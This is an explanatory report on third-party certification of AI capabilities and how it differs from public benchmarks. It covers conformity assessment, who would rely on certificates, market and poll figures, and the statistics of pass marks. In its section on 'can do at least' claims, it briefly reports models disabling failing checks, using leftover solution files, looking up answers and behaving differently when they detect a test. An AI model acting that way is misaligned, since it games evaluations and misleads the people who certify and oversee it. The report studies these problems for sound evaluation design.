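# Third-party certification of AI capabilities and how it differs from open public benchmarks

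## Benchmarks, tests, audits and certificates: the basic terms

A capability certificate is a signed statement by an outside body that a named version of an AI system meets, or stays below, a stated level of ability under stated conditions. The people who rely on it, such as buyers, insurers, regulators or courts, did not do the testing themselves. Such certificates are still rare. Most of what the public knows about what AI systems can do comes from open public benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone may use to test a system and report the results.

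Benchmarking and certification both involve giving a system tasks and counting how many it gets right, so people can easily mistake a good benchmark score for a kind of certificate. Researchers developed benchmarks to compare methods, while certification developed around the trade in goods such as cables and kettles and uses much stricter terms than the AI field does.

### How a public benchmark works

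*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with an evaluation metric, which together represent a task or a set of capabilities. The definition also requires that a research community adopt the benchmark as its common framework for comparing methods. A company's in-house test has data and a metric too, but it gives outsiders nothing to compare.

MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, became a standard test for language models. To build a benchmark like this, researchers collect questions with known answers and keep them apart from the training data. They specify the task (what the system receives and what form its answer must take) and the metric, usually a single number. A system that picks the right option on 870 of 1,000 questions has an accuracy of 87%. The test then runs without direct human intervention, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*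 (2025) describes it, with software feeding in the questions and marking the answers. When the answers are free text, evaluators often use a second language model to mark them. *Reality Check* (2025) attributes this to the limits on what anyone can analyse at scale. The scores go onto a public ranking called a leaderboard, and the top system counts as the state of the art.

Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark on it. Very often the developer does this and publishes the scores along with the model, but a university group can run the same test, and nobody has to approve the result.

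Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, trace benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s. It follows the reasoning of a controlled experiment: if the test conditions stay constant, any difference between two systems' results must come from the systems. That makes benchmarks good for choosing between methods and for tracking progress over the years, as ImageNet did for image recognition. When a benchmark is open, a sceptic can also rerun the test, read the questions and publicly report wrong answers in the key. This is easier still when researchers publish results question by question instead of as one average.

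Open benchmarks also have limitations, according to Burden and colleagues. Published questions can end up in the data on which developers train their systems, a problem known as contamination. Repeated testing on one benchmark favors systems that suit that benchmark. A score also reflects a particular set of questions, so it may not carry over to other work. These limitations matter more now that benchmark results inform investment than they did when mainly researchers read leaderboards. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach a top score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

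"Capability evaluation" is the broader term, and its meaning varies. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition that covers a system's planned, unplanned, emerging and dangerous capabilities. Burden and colleagues observe that developers and regulators use the phrase to ask whether a system is safe to deploy, while a company considering adopting the system uses it to ask whether the system can take over an office job. They also separate three motives for evaluation, which are comparing systems, understanding them, and gaining assurance, meaning knowledge of the conditions under which a system works reliably or of a bound on its bad behaviour. Benchmarks are used for comparison, while certificates are meant to provide assurance, for which the older vocabulary of conformity assessment is more useful.

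### How a kettle gets its certificate

Conformity assessment is the general term for testing, inspection, audit and certification against a stated requirement. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain its terms, and most of the definitions below are based on their *Conformity assessment* (2020).

Certification starts with a written requirement. For kettles of up to ten litres, this is IEC 60335-2-15, a safety standard for household appliances that heat liquids (IEC, 2024). *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019), published by IECEE, the IEC's certification system for electrical goods, describes the steps. The manufacturer applies to a national certification body, which assigns a testing laboratory. The laboratory tests the kettle against the standard and writes a test report. The certification body reviews the report and issues a certificate if it finds the report in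 order. The manufacturer can then send both documents to certification bodies in other countries, which normally grant their own national marks without testing the kettle again.

The laboratory tests representative samples, usually destroying them. IECEE's *Testing laboratories* contrasts these "type tests" with the lighter routine tests that the manufacturer performs on every appliance, and with field tests, in which inspectors take random samples off the market. A kettle's certificate therefore rests on tests of a few kettles and some reason to believe that the ones in the shops are the same. A similar problem arises with software, since a developer can change a model without changing its name. Repeated checks after certification are called surveillance. If they reveal a problem, the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it.

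AI discussions tend to skip the step from test report to certificate. A test determines some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, points out that a test does not include a statement that the thing is good enough. Someone makes that statement later, after reviewing the evidence and reaching a decision, and the technical term for it is an attestation. Certification is attestation by a third party. In these terms, a benchmark score is at most the content of a test report. It is a number recorded after running a procedure, before anyone has decided what that number is good enough for.

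In an audit, the auditor gathers records, statements and other information and judges them against requirements defined beforehand. A laboratory can test a kettle without knowing anything about the factory, while an auditor may review only the factory's quality procedures. People in AI policy use these terms more loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, finds that they use auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and assurance interchangeably.

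A third party is independent of a product's provider and has no user's interest in the product. The provider is the first party, and the second party is someone with a user's interest, typically the buyer. The kettle maker may test its own kettle and publish a declaration that it conforms, which Carnahan and Phelps consider suitable where the risk is low, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. But the maker cannot certify the kettle, because only a third party can certify, by definition. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an external body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first party, so a consultancy that tests a model on the developer's instructions may not be a third party. Bogen suggests asking who decides which systems the assessor sees, which questions it may ask, and whether it can publish its findings.

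Governments fit the scheme badly. ISO/IEC give consumer-protection regulators as an example of a second party, but NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* lists government separately as a fourth party. The difference hardly matters for a product like a kettle, but it might for AI, because government institutes have begun to test the most advanced models themselves.

### Who does what

Four roles recur in any such arrangement, and one organisation can hold more than one of them.

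The scheme owner writes and maintains the scheme, which is the set of rules for what the certificate covers, how long it lasts, which tests apply and what checks follow. A regulator, a trade association or a certification body can own a scheme, and the owner need not operate it. The laboratory tests the product and reports the results. The certification body decides whether to issue the certificate and, later, whether to keep or withdraw it. The accreditation body examines laboratories and certification bodies rather than products. Accreditation is its formal recognition that they are competent, impartial and consistent in their work.

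Carnahan and Phelps give the example of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which requires certain products used at work to meet safety requirements but leaves testing and certification to private bodies that it recognises and audits. To be recognised, a body must comply with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for competent laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, as well as the agency's own policies.

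Accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and undergo peer assessment by staff of similar bodies. International agreements between them allow one country to accept another's results. Since January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), has combined the work of the two world bodies that used to handle this, one for laboratories and one for certification. The system ultimately relies on peer judgement, which works tolerably well where everyone agrees what a competent test looks like.

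Any certificate has two limits, however good the chain behind it. First, it covers only what the requirement covers. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a coffee pot certified to a standard for the safety of its cord. The certificate would be accurate even if the heating element caught fire, because the standard covers only the cord. Second, ISO/IEC note that the assurance a certificate conveys does not by itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee, so whether a disappointed buyer can recover anything depends on contracts and the law.

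### Four things that people call "AI certification"

The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) uses "certification" to mean an outside party's formal confirmation that a company, its staff, its systems or its products meet a stated standard. This ordinary usage covers at least four kinds of document.

A person can hold a certificate for having passed an examination in, for instance, AI auditing. It tells an employer about the person.

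A management-system certificate covers how a company runs its processes, such as who approves a release, how staff record risks and whether anyone reviews the records. An auditor checks the company's policies and whether it follows them. This is by far the most common kind of certificate, usually issued against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. It is also the easiest to misread. The Certification Working Group warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, which come under different standards and procedures. A company can meet the requirements for a management-system certificate and still sell a model that is bad at arithmetic.

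A safety certificate would cover the system itself, particularly whether it causes harm or resists misuse. The kettle's certificate is of this type and doesn't cover how fast the water boils.

A capability certificate concerns what an AI system can do. The closest equivalent among household goods is probably the American ENERGY STAR label, where independent certification backs a claim about energy performance. Ability and safety are harder to separate in AI than in household products, because some AI abilities are themselves dangerous. A statement that a model cannot give useful help with building a weapon describes its ability, though a regulator would want it for safety reasons. The definition of a capability certificate therefore includes staying below a level as well as reaching one. A statement that the model refuses such requests describes its safeguards, and the model may still have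 the ability.

### A score and a certificate side by side

Certifying AI ability differs from certifying a kettle in how much of the test can safely be public. Publishing the kettle standard does no harm, because a kettle designed to pass the electrical tests is more or less a safe kettle. But a developer who trains a model on the questions of a published test may have only taught it to answer those questions. A certifier of AI ability therefore has a reason to publish the requirement and keep the tasks secret, which appliance certifiers rarely need to do.

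The table sets an open public benchmark against a capability certificate as a full scheme would issue it.

| | Benchmark score | Capability certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Comparing methods and tracking progress | Supporting a decision to buy, insure, permit or deploy |
| Audience | Researchers and developers, with press and investors reading along | Parties who rely on the statement: buyers, insurers, regulators, courts |
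| Secrecy of tasks | Tasks are public, often with the answers | Requirement is public; at least some tasks stay hidden from the developer |
| Who runs the test | Anyone, often the developer | A laboratory independent of developer and buyer |
| Fixed in advance | Tasks and scoring rule | Also the system version, the test conditions, the pass mark and the scope of the claim |
| How long the result holds | No end date; newer results overtake it | Until it expires, the system changes or the issuer withdraws it |
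| Who answers for an error | Nobody in particular; anyone may publish a correction | The certification body, as far as contract and law provide |

Real arrangements often fall between the two columns. In July 2026, for example, NIST announced a programme that scores models on data their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The hidden data fits the right-hand column, but the stated aim of helping developers understand how their models perform fits the left.

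### From the first calls to the laws of 2026

Calls to certify AI systems grew around 2020. In February of that year, the European Commission published a white paper on AI that proposed conformity assessment before sale for high-risk uses and a voluntary label for the rest. Two research institutes and the World Economic Forum launched the Certification Working Group, which began its own studies in 2021. Discussion at that stage focused mostly on fairness, bias and trustworthiness, and much less on measuring what a system could do.

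The success of ChatGPT and similar systems in late 2022 and 2023 widened the subject. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes voluntary certification, which could help buyers navigate the market, and mandatory certification before release, which would amount to a licence. Commenters disagreed about mandatory certification. OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of the most capable models, while Engine, a startup advocacy group, predicted a "regulatory moat" around the large companies. The agency thought it impractical to require certificates for every AI system.

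In April 2024 the Certification Working Group described AI certification as "almost ready but not running yet". Certification bodies with experience of complex software already existed, but the group found a lack of customer demand, of standards ready for use and, above all, of a decision by governments about what certification should achieve. In the group's view, the European Union's AI Act depended on an unfinished certification system.

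By 2026 the discussion had moved to legislatures. That September the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, surveyed state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). One of the state measures, California's SB 813, uses the term "independent verification organization" for a private assessor designated by the government. Most of the proposals use the term "assessment", which is broader than "certification" and includes evaluating, auditing and verifying. Measurement itself remained difficult. Early in 2026 NIST was still collecting comments on a first draft of good practice for running automated benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

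## Who would rely on a certificate: interviews and surveys

Six groups could act on a capability certificate: buyers, insurers, regulators, courts, the general public and rival developers. They make different decisions, so different mistakes would harm each group most.

| Audience | Decision the certificate would inform | Error that would hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Whether to buy the system, and for which work | The system does less than the certificate states |
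| Insurer | Whether to cover losses from the system, and at what premium | The system fails more often than the certificate implies, so premiums are too low |
| Regulator | Whether to allow a release, and with which safeguards | The system can do more than the certificate states |
| Court | Whether a company took reasonable care | The certificate covers a different version or use from the one that caused the harm |
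| General public | Whether to use a product or accept its use by others | People read the mark as covering more than it does |
| Rival developer | Whether to dispute a competitor's claim or seek a certificate too | The competitor passed an easier test |

Suppose a model completes a task in three out of ten attempts. A company that needs the task done every day would want the certificate to count that as a failure. If the task is breaking into a bank's software, a regulator would want the certificate to count the same result as a capability, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. A single pass mark could therefore hardly serve both the company and the regulator.

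Researchers studying what these groups want have mostly interviewed companies that use AI and people who sell assessments, while pollsters have surveyed the public. Few studies have asked judges or rival developers, so their needs must be inferred from the decisions they make.

### Buyers and insurers

Fathom's *The Missing Layer* (2026) draws on several months of conversations with leaders in healthcare, financial services, real estate and AI assurance. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, and it includes tests, audits and advice. Fathom sponsored SB 813, the California bill on independent verification organizations, so it had an interest in finding that the market needs them. Fathom quotes four people by name but does not say how many interviews it held or how it chose people.

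Dave Garland, a managing partner at the investment arm of the US National Association of Realtors, complained that older industries carry all the liability for systems that they neither control nor fully audit. Garland distrusts much of the evidence that vendors offer, and considers it marketing when a small compliance firm takes a fee to approve a carefully limited demonstration. Vendors also borrow the reputation of the famous model underneath their product. Garland compared this to calling a car safe because its engine is reliable, even though the maker fitted a faulty steering wheel. A property firm with an accurate capability certificate for the underlying model would still not know whether the lease-analysis tool built on that model reads leases correctly.

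Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, said that bringing in outside auditors for every use of AI would be unworkable, but that it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. Mount Sinai already monitors its AI-assisted clinical tools with language models as judges, human sign-off and measured error rates. Nadkarni also thought that AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves, would need continuous controls as well as checks before deployment. A certificate based on one round of testing would not meet that need.

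Other buyers want to test products themselves. In a survey of business buyers published by Fortune (2026), respondents had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance, and wanted to see a product work on their own data before committing. A certificate might help them decide which products to try, but it would probably not replace the trial, since the certifier would have tested the system on other data.

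According to Fathom, insurers avoid insuring AI systems because they cannot see how the systems work and lack the claims history and outside evaluations they use to price other risks. This is plausible, but none of the four people quoted works for an insurer. A certificate that reports only a pass would also be of little help in setting a premium, which depends on how often the system fails in use and what each failure costs. A measured failure rate would be more useful.

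A developer might also pay for a certificate to use in court, even if no customer asks to see it. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme under which a certificate from a state-approved body would help a company defend itself but not shield it entirely.

### The people who would issue certificates

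For a companion piece, *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom interviewed people who assess AI systems for a living. The piece quotes three of them, again without giving the sample size. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that clear standards do not exist, so every engagement involves helping the client define a good result. A kettle maker, by contrast, cannot negotiate the electrical standard with the testing laboratory. An assessment against negotiated criteria may be careful and useful to the client, but an outsider cannot tell how demanding the criteria were or compare the result with another firm's.

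Shea Brown, head of the audit firm BABL AI, said agents pose a similar problem because they can meet so many situations that a repeatable test is very hard to build. If the developer hasn't set up the means for such a test, an outside auditor can attack the system to look for faults, or test its components and then judge that the whole is probably safe. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that "AI audit" can refer to such different activities that assessors first need a clear description of what they are evaluating.

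Brown would start with accreditation, because clients cannot tell which assessors are competent. Brown also wants specialist insurance for assessors, and Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent ones. All three sell assessment or compliance services, and rules that favor outside assessment would bring them customers. Their requests for new institutions therefore deserve somewhat less weight than their admissions that standards and tests are missing, which hardly help them sell their services.

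Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, disclose more about their method. Working for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, they held 15 semi-structured interviews between November 2024 and February 2025. They recruited from audit firms, model evaluators, standards bodies and organisations that train or certify assessors, and sought out people with experience in other fields such as privacy. They did not recruit buyers as a group. Brown also took part in this study, so its findings and Fathom's are not fully independent.

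The interviewees agreed that assurance should check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them, and that it requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They disagreed about what counts as an audit. Nearly all favoured some form of certification or accreditation, by which they usually meant credentials for assessors rather than certificates for AI systems. Many suggested their own organisation should issue these credentials. Groves and colleagues acknowledge such incentives and call their evidence partial.

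Several interviewees criticised existing standards for checking whether a company has a process but not how well it carries that process out. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, by doing very little or an enormous amount. Another interviewee criticised New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. The audit measures bias with a fixed metric but doesn't measure overall accuracy, so a tool that chose equally badly from every group could pass. Passing therefore doesn't show a buyer that the tool finds good candidates.

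Groves and colleagues also define a third party more strictly than the international standards do. They say a third-party assessor has no contract with the developer under review, and they call an auditor the developer hires a second party. ISO and IEC could still count a hired certifier as a third party. When a survey finds support for "independent" testing, it is often unclear which arrangement respondents have in mind.

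One interviewee described a case in which certification brought in business. A multinational consulting firm asked a smaller company it was working with to go through a certification process. The process was very intensive, but afterwards the smaller company could also work with many of the consulting firm's competitors. This is a single anecdote from someone in the auditing field, but it is better evidence of demand than a general statement that the market needs trust, because the company put substantial effort into certification.

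### What the British market figures measure

Spending is stronger evidence than stated need, and the UK government has tried to estimate it. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK and employ about 12,600 people. It estimates their gross value added, roughly the value of their output minus the goods and services they buy in, at £1.01 billion.

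Little of that money can have been spent on capability certificates. Only 84 of the 524 suppliers specialise in assurance, while 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do the assurance work in-house. Suppliers mainly sell advice, training and technical tools, and DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the country. The £1.01 billion shows that companies put resources into managing AI risk, a much broader activity than paying an outsider to certify what a system can do.

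Estimates of future demand are even rougher. DSIT calculated that companies might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than current sales, but this range includes no orders that suppliers had to turn away. Two government forecasts of the market's size in 2035 are little help in judging whether anyone would pay for a certificate. DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion if it kept growing at its recent rate. Less than a year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) forecast £18.8 billion, assuming that barriers to AI adoption fall.

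DSIT also drew on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and on interviews with 30 senior leaders in self-driving vehicles, finance and recruitment. In the survey, 94% of business leaders were familiar with performance testing, but only 61% with conformity assessment and 35% with red-teaming. The accompanying economic analysis found that most users of assurance buy it to limit damage to their reputation. A company with that motive might be content with a recognised badge even if the test behind it was easy, whereas an insurer or regulator would need the test to be hard.

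The UK government names four barriers to the growth of independent assurance. Buyers cannot easily judge the quality of assessors' services. Assessors struggle to hire people who combine machine learning with law and governance. Companies often refuse assessors access to models or data, partly to protect commercial confidentiality. There are also few places where developers and assessors can work together on new test methods. The government chose to start by building a profession of assessors, and its plan does not cover certification of AI products.

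These barriers mostly concern supply, but weak demand may be the bigger problem. Groves and colleagues cite evidence that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply, and two of their interviewees saw too little incentive to use assurance without regulation and liability. Executives can sincerely say they want independent evidence and still decline to pay for it, especially if they expect a competitor to buy AI systems without it.

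### The general public

The most detailed evidence on the general public comes from focus groups that the UK government commissioned. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes discussions with 35 people, who each took part in two 90-minute sessions a week apart. The researchers chose people who varied in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and confidence in technology. The sample is too small to estimate percentages for the public, but the discussions can show how people reason.

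Participants liked certification because it saved them from investigating a product themselves, and they compared it to the British Lion mark on eggs. Most had little interest in how the certifier reached its decision. They cared more about who the certifier was, and wanted an independent body with expertise in AI. A certificate was not enough for uses that seemed dangerous, and many of the less digitally confident participants would not trust even a certified self-driving car.

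The researchers also tested phrases for different kinds of certificate. Most participants found "a certified product" the clearest. Participants liked "an AI product developed by a certified AI company" least, because they assumed the developer would be checking its own work. Of the phrases tested, this one is the closest to a management-system certificate, so consumers may find such certificates unconvincing when companies advertise them.

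Opinion polls show broad support for independent testing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, in which 89% supported mandatory third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The firm recruited respondents by random postal address, random text message and online targeting. An earlier national Gallup survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, while 48% wanted the government to run them and 37% the companies themselves. Respondents could evidently choose more than one.

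Support also crosses party lines. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing and 17% voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Results abroad are similar. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that about nine in ten Australians favored safeguards that include safety testing and independent audits, and Global Government Forum reported that 89% of people in a British poll considered independent regulation of AI important.

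Support at this level probably reflects a real preference, but respondents could favor outside review without having to pay for it or wait longer for a product. When Vigers and Lall asked about one such trade-off, 80% still wanted rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, though that question concerned rules in general. The poll questions were also about safety, so they give little indication of whether people want a certificate of how well a system does its job.

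They also do not settle who should issue certificates. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or the AI company Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The question did not include an independent body as an option. Many people also seem to believe that certification is already compulsory. Groves and colleagues cite a British poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly thought that AI tools need a certificate before they reach the market. The figure probably comes from an online survey of 2,011 people described in *New Polling for the Center for Long Term Resilience (CLTR)* (Murphy, 2025). People who believe certification is compulsory may assume that somebody has checked any AI product on sale.

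## What a certificate would have to state: the theory of measurement

ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires a certificate to identify the certification body and the client, give the date, the scope and any expiry date, and carry an authorised signature (IAS, *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist*, 2021). "Scope" means the product, the scheme, and the dated standards that the product meets (European Union Agency for Railways, *Scope of certification*). This is almost enough for a kettle, because the standard it meets fixes the tests, the limits and the conditions. The AI assessors whom Fathom interviewed had no such standard to cite, so an AI certificate would have to include most of this detail itself.

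Suppose a property firm wants to buy a system that answers questions about office leases. Staff will upload a lease and ask what the rent is or when the tenant may leave, and the firm needs at least 90% of the answers to be right. A laboratory asks the system 200 questions, and it answers 184 of them (92%) correctly. Before the firm can rely on that number, it needs to know exactly which system the laboratory tested and which leases and questions it used.

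### The exact system

An AI lease reader is usually a language model with other software around it. The vendor writes standing instructions for the model, adds a tool that searches the document, chooses how much computing the model may use for each answer, and sets safeguards that make it refuse some requests. Changing any of these can change the score, so the certificate has to identify all of them along with the model version.

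*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists what to record about a test, including the model version, the settings, the prompt templates, the scoring method and the exact version of the test code. The network is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its list also includes the provider, meaning the company whose computers run the model. Two providers can offer the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save computing or accepts only shorter documents. A firm that buys the certified model through a different provider may therefore get a version that is worse at reading leases.

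Under the guidance, evaluators should also record whether safeguards were on or off. A score from one setting can't replace a score from the other, even if both are correct. The property firm will use the system with its safeguards on, so it needs a score obtained that way. A regulator who wants to know what the model could do for a criminal needs results with the safeguards off, because criminals look for ways around them.

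*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI assurance for nearly always examining the model and rarely the deployed system. The paper was written for the Digital Trust Council and advocates certification, but buyers have the same complaint. Dave Garland's comparison with a good engine and a faulty steering wheel made this point.

European Accreditation's *Question on Reporting* explains that every accredited test report must state that its results relate only to the items tested. This limit matters for the many customers who send their documents to a provider's computers, because they cannot see whether the model there is still the one the laboratory tested. It should matter less for customers who receive their own copy, since copies of a model, unlike physical products, can be identical.

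### The ability and the conditions of use

The claim that a model "reads leases" is too vague to certify. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure, so validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Some abilities, such as accuracy in arithmetic, are directly measurable. Others, such as intelligence, are abstractions that a tester can only infer from other evidence. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

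The guide's best example concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. If a system solves a set of olympiad problems correctly, the result supports the claim that it can solve problems of that kind. The broader claim that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert may be true, but it needs other evidence, because expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which the problems may not test. Since the guide appeared in September 2025, AI systems have produced research-level proofs, which are far more direct evidence of general mathematical ability than any olympiad score.

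Many benchmarks are only loosely connected to the claims they are used to support. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Benchmarks published since then may do better.

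The choice of questions can also distort a result without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics examination that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers. A random sample from all the relevant tasks would avoid this, but only 7% of the benchmarks relied on random sampling alone. For the lease reader, the laboratory would have to draw at random from the kinds of lease the firm handles. PJLA's *Reporting Results* (2024), a guide to laboratory reports, notes that an accredited report must already refer to the sampling plan where it affects the validity of the results.

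Terms borrowed from human examinations need particular care. *Evaluation Cards*, a review of advice on AI testing, warns that constructs validated for humans may not apply to AI systems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government agency NIST, reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models. A certificate for "graduate-level" science could therefore mislead a buyer who assumes that undergraduate questions must be easier for the system.

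Psychologists check construct validity partly by comparing tests. Two tests of the same ability should rank people in a similar order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same concept often rank models differently, so two certifiers could each choose a respectable test of, for example, bias and favor different systems. Agreement between tests would be some evidence of validity but not proof, since few benchmarks have had their validity checked and two bad tests can share a fault.

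The easiest remedy is to narrow the claim. The certificate could cover "finding the rent, the end date and the break dates in typed, English-language office leases of up to 100 pages". The test tasks would then closely match the work, so little would have to be inferred from one to the other. The certificate should also state the conditions of use. If property lawyers wrote the test questions, the result may not hold for a receptionist whose questions are less clear.

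### "Can do at least" and "cannot do more than"

The lease certificate is a claim that a system can do at least a certain amount. Genuine success on a fair sample of tasks supports this claim directly, because the tester has seen the system do the work. The International Network lists successes that were not genuine, in which models looked up answers online, disabled the checks they were failing or used solution files that testers had left in the test environment. Contamination of the training data has a similar effect.

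A regulator may instead want to know that a model's abilities stay below a certain level, for example that it cannot break into a bank's software. The evidence for this is a record of failures, but a model can fail for many reasons besides lack of ability. The prompt may have been unclear, safeguards may have made the model refuse, the provider may have been running a faulty copy, or the testers may have allowed too little computing time. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and the International Network notes that this is possible even when a model doesn't mention being tested. Elicitation is the work of removing such obstacles so that a system shows its full ability, and the more thorough it is, the more strongly a failure suggests that the model lacks the ability.

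An accurate certificate that a model cannot do something would therefore state who the testers were, which tools and extra training they gave the model, how much computing power they used, and how many attempts they allowed. The claim would then be that this team, with these resources, did not get the model to do it. That is weaker than claiming that the model cannot do it, but a regulator can compare the team's resources with those of a plausible attacker.

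The certificate also has to state whether its success rate is for a single attempt or for several. A model that completes a task in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

Elicitation affects "can" claims too, in the opposite direction. If experts spend weeks perfecting the prompts, they may get results that no customer will match. They may also fit their prompts to the peculiarities of the test questions. The International Network calls tuning on the questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for a single final test. With that split, a laboratory with 1,000 lease questions would have 200 to 300 left for the score on the certificate, and 200 is too few.

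### How strong is 184 out of 200?

Laboratories need a decision rule before they can declare a result a pass. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), published by the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, describes two common kinds. Under simple acceptance, any measured value on the right side of the limit passes, as long as the measurement is precise enough. For a value exactly at the limit, the risk of a false decision is 50%. The other kind uses a guard band, a safety margin that the laboratory adds to the pass mark. If the margin is as wide as the 95% uncertainty of the measurement, the risk of wrongly passing a product drops to 2.5%.

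When each answer is marked right or wrong, the margin depends on the number of questions. Suppose the lease reader's true rate, meaning its success rate over an unlimited number of such questions, is 90%. Its scores on sets of 200 independent questions would vary around 90% with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of the scores would fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 4.2 points, of 90%. A score of 92% is well inside that range, so the system could easily have a true rate of 90% or a little less.

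The 95% Wilson interval, a standard tool for proportions, contains all the true rates compatible with a score in this sense. For 184 out of 200, it runs from 87.4% to 95.0%. Its lower end is below 90%, so the lease reader would not be certified under a guard-band rule, which would require at least 189 correct answers.

More questions narrow the interval. For tests of different lengths, the table gives the interval for a score of 92% and the chance that a system with a true rate of 92% would pass.

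| Independent questions | 95% interval for a score of 92% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 92% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87.4% to 95.0% | about 12% |
| 500 | 89.3% to 94.1% | about 29% |
| 865 | 90.0% to 93.6% | about 50% |
| 1,670 | 90.6% to 93.2% | about 80% |

A score of 92% is therefore enough once the test has about 865 questions. (A simpler textbook formula gives about 700, but it tends to understate the uncertainty when scores are near 100%.) With 865 questions, a system with a true rate of 92% still has only an even chance of passing, because it will score below 92% about half the time. A developer who wants an 80% chance would need about 1,670 questions.

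So a short test with a strict rule mostly harms developers whose systems deserve to pass. If the certifier drops the guard band to be fair to them, buyers bear the risk instead. With 200 questions and a plain 90% pass mark, a system with a true rate of 88% would pass more than one time in five. UKAS also allows rules with a "retest" result between pass and fail, which would suit the lease reader. The certifier would have to fix the number of extra questions in advance, because a developer who can keep retaking a test will eventually pass by chance.

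Most benchmark papers do not report the information needed for such a decision. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Some buyers care less about the average than about a rare, expensive error, such as inventing a lease clause. If the laboratory sees no such error in n independent trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below roughly 3/n, the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be 1.5%. Claiming fewer than one failure in 1,000 at the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,750 trials if one failure occurs.

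The same rule applies to claims that a model cannot do something. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a break-in, its success rate with the same prompts and tools could still be 3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Better prompts or tools could raise the rate further, and the rule doesn't limit how far.

### Related tasks and changing users

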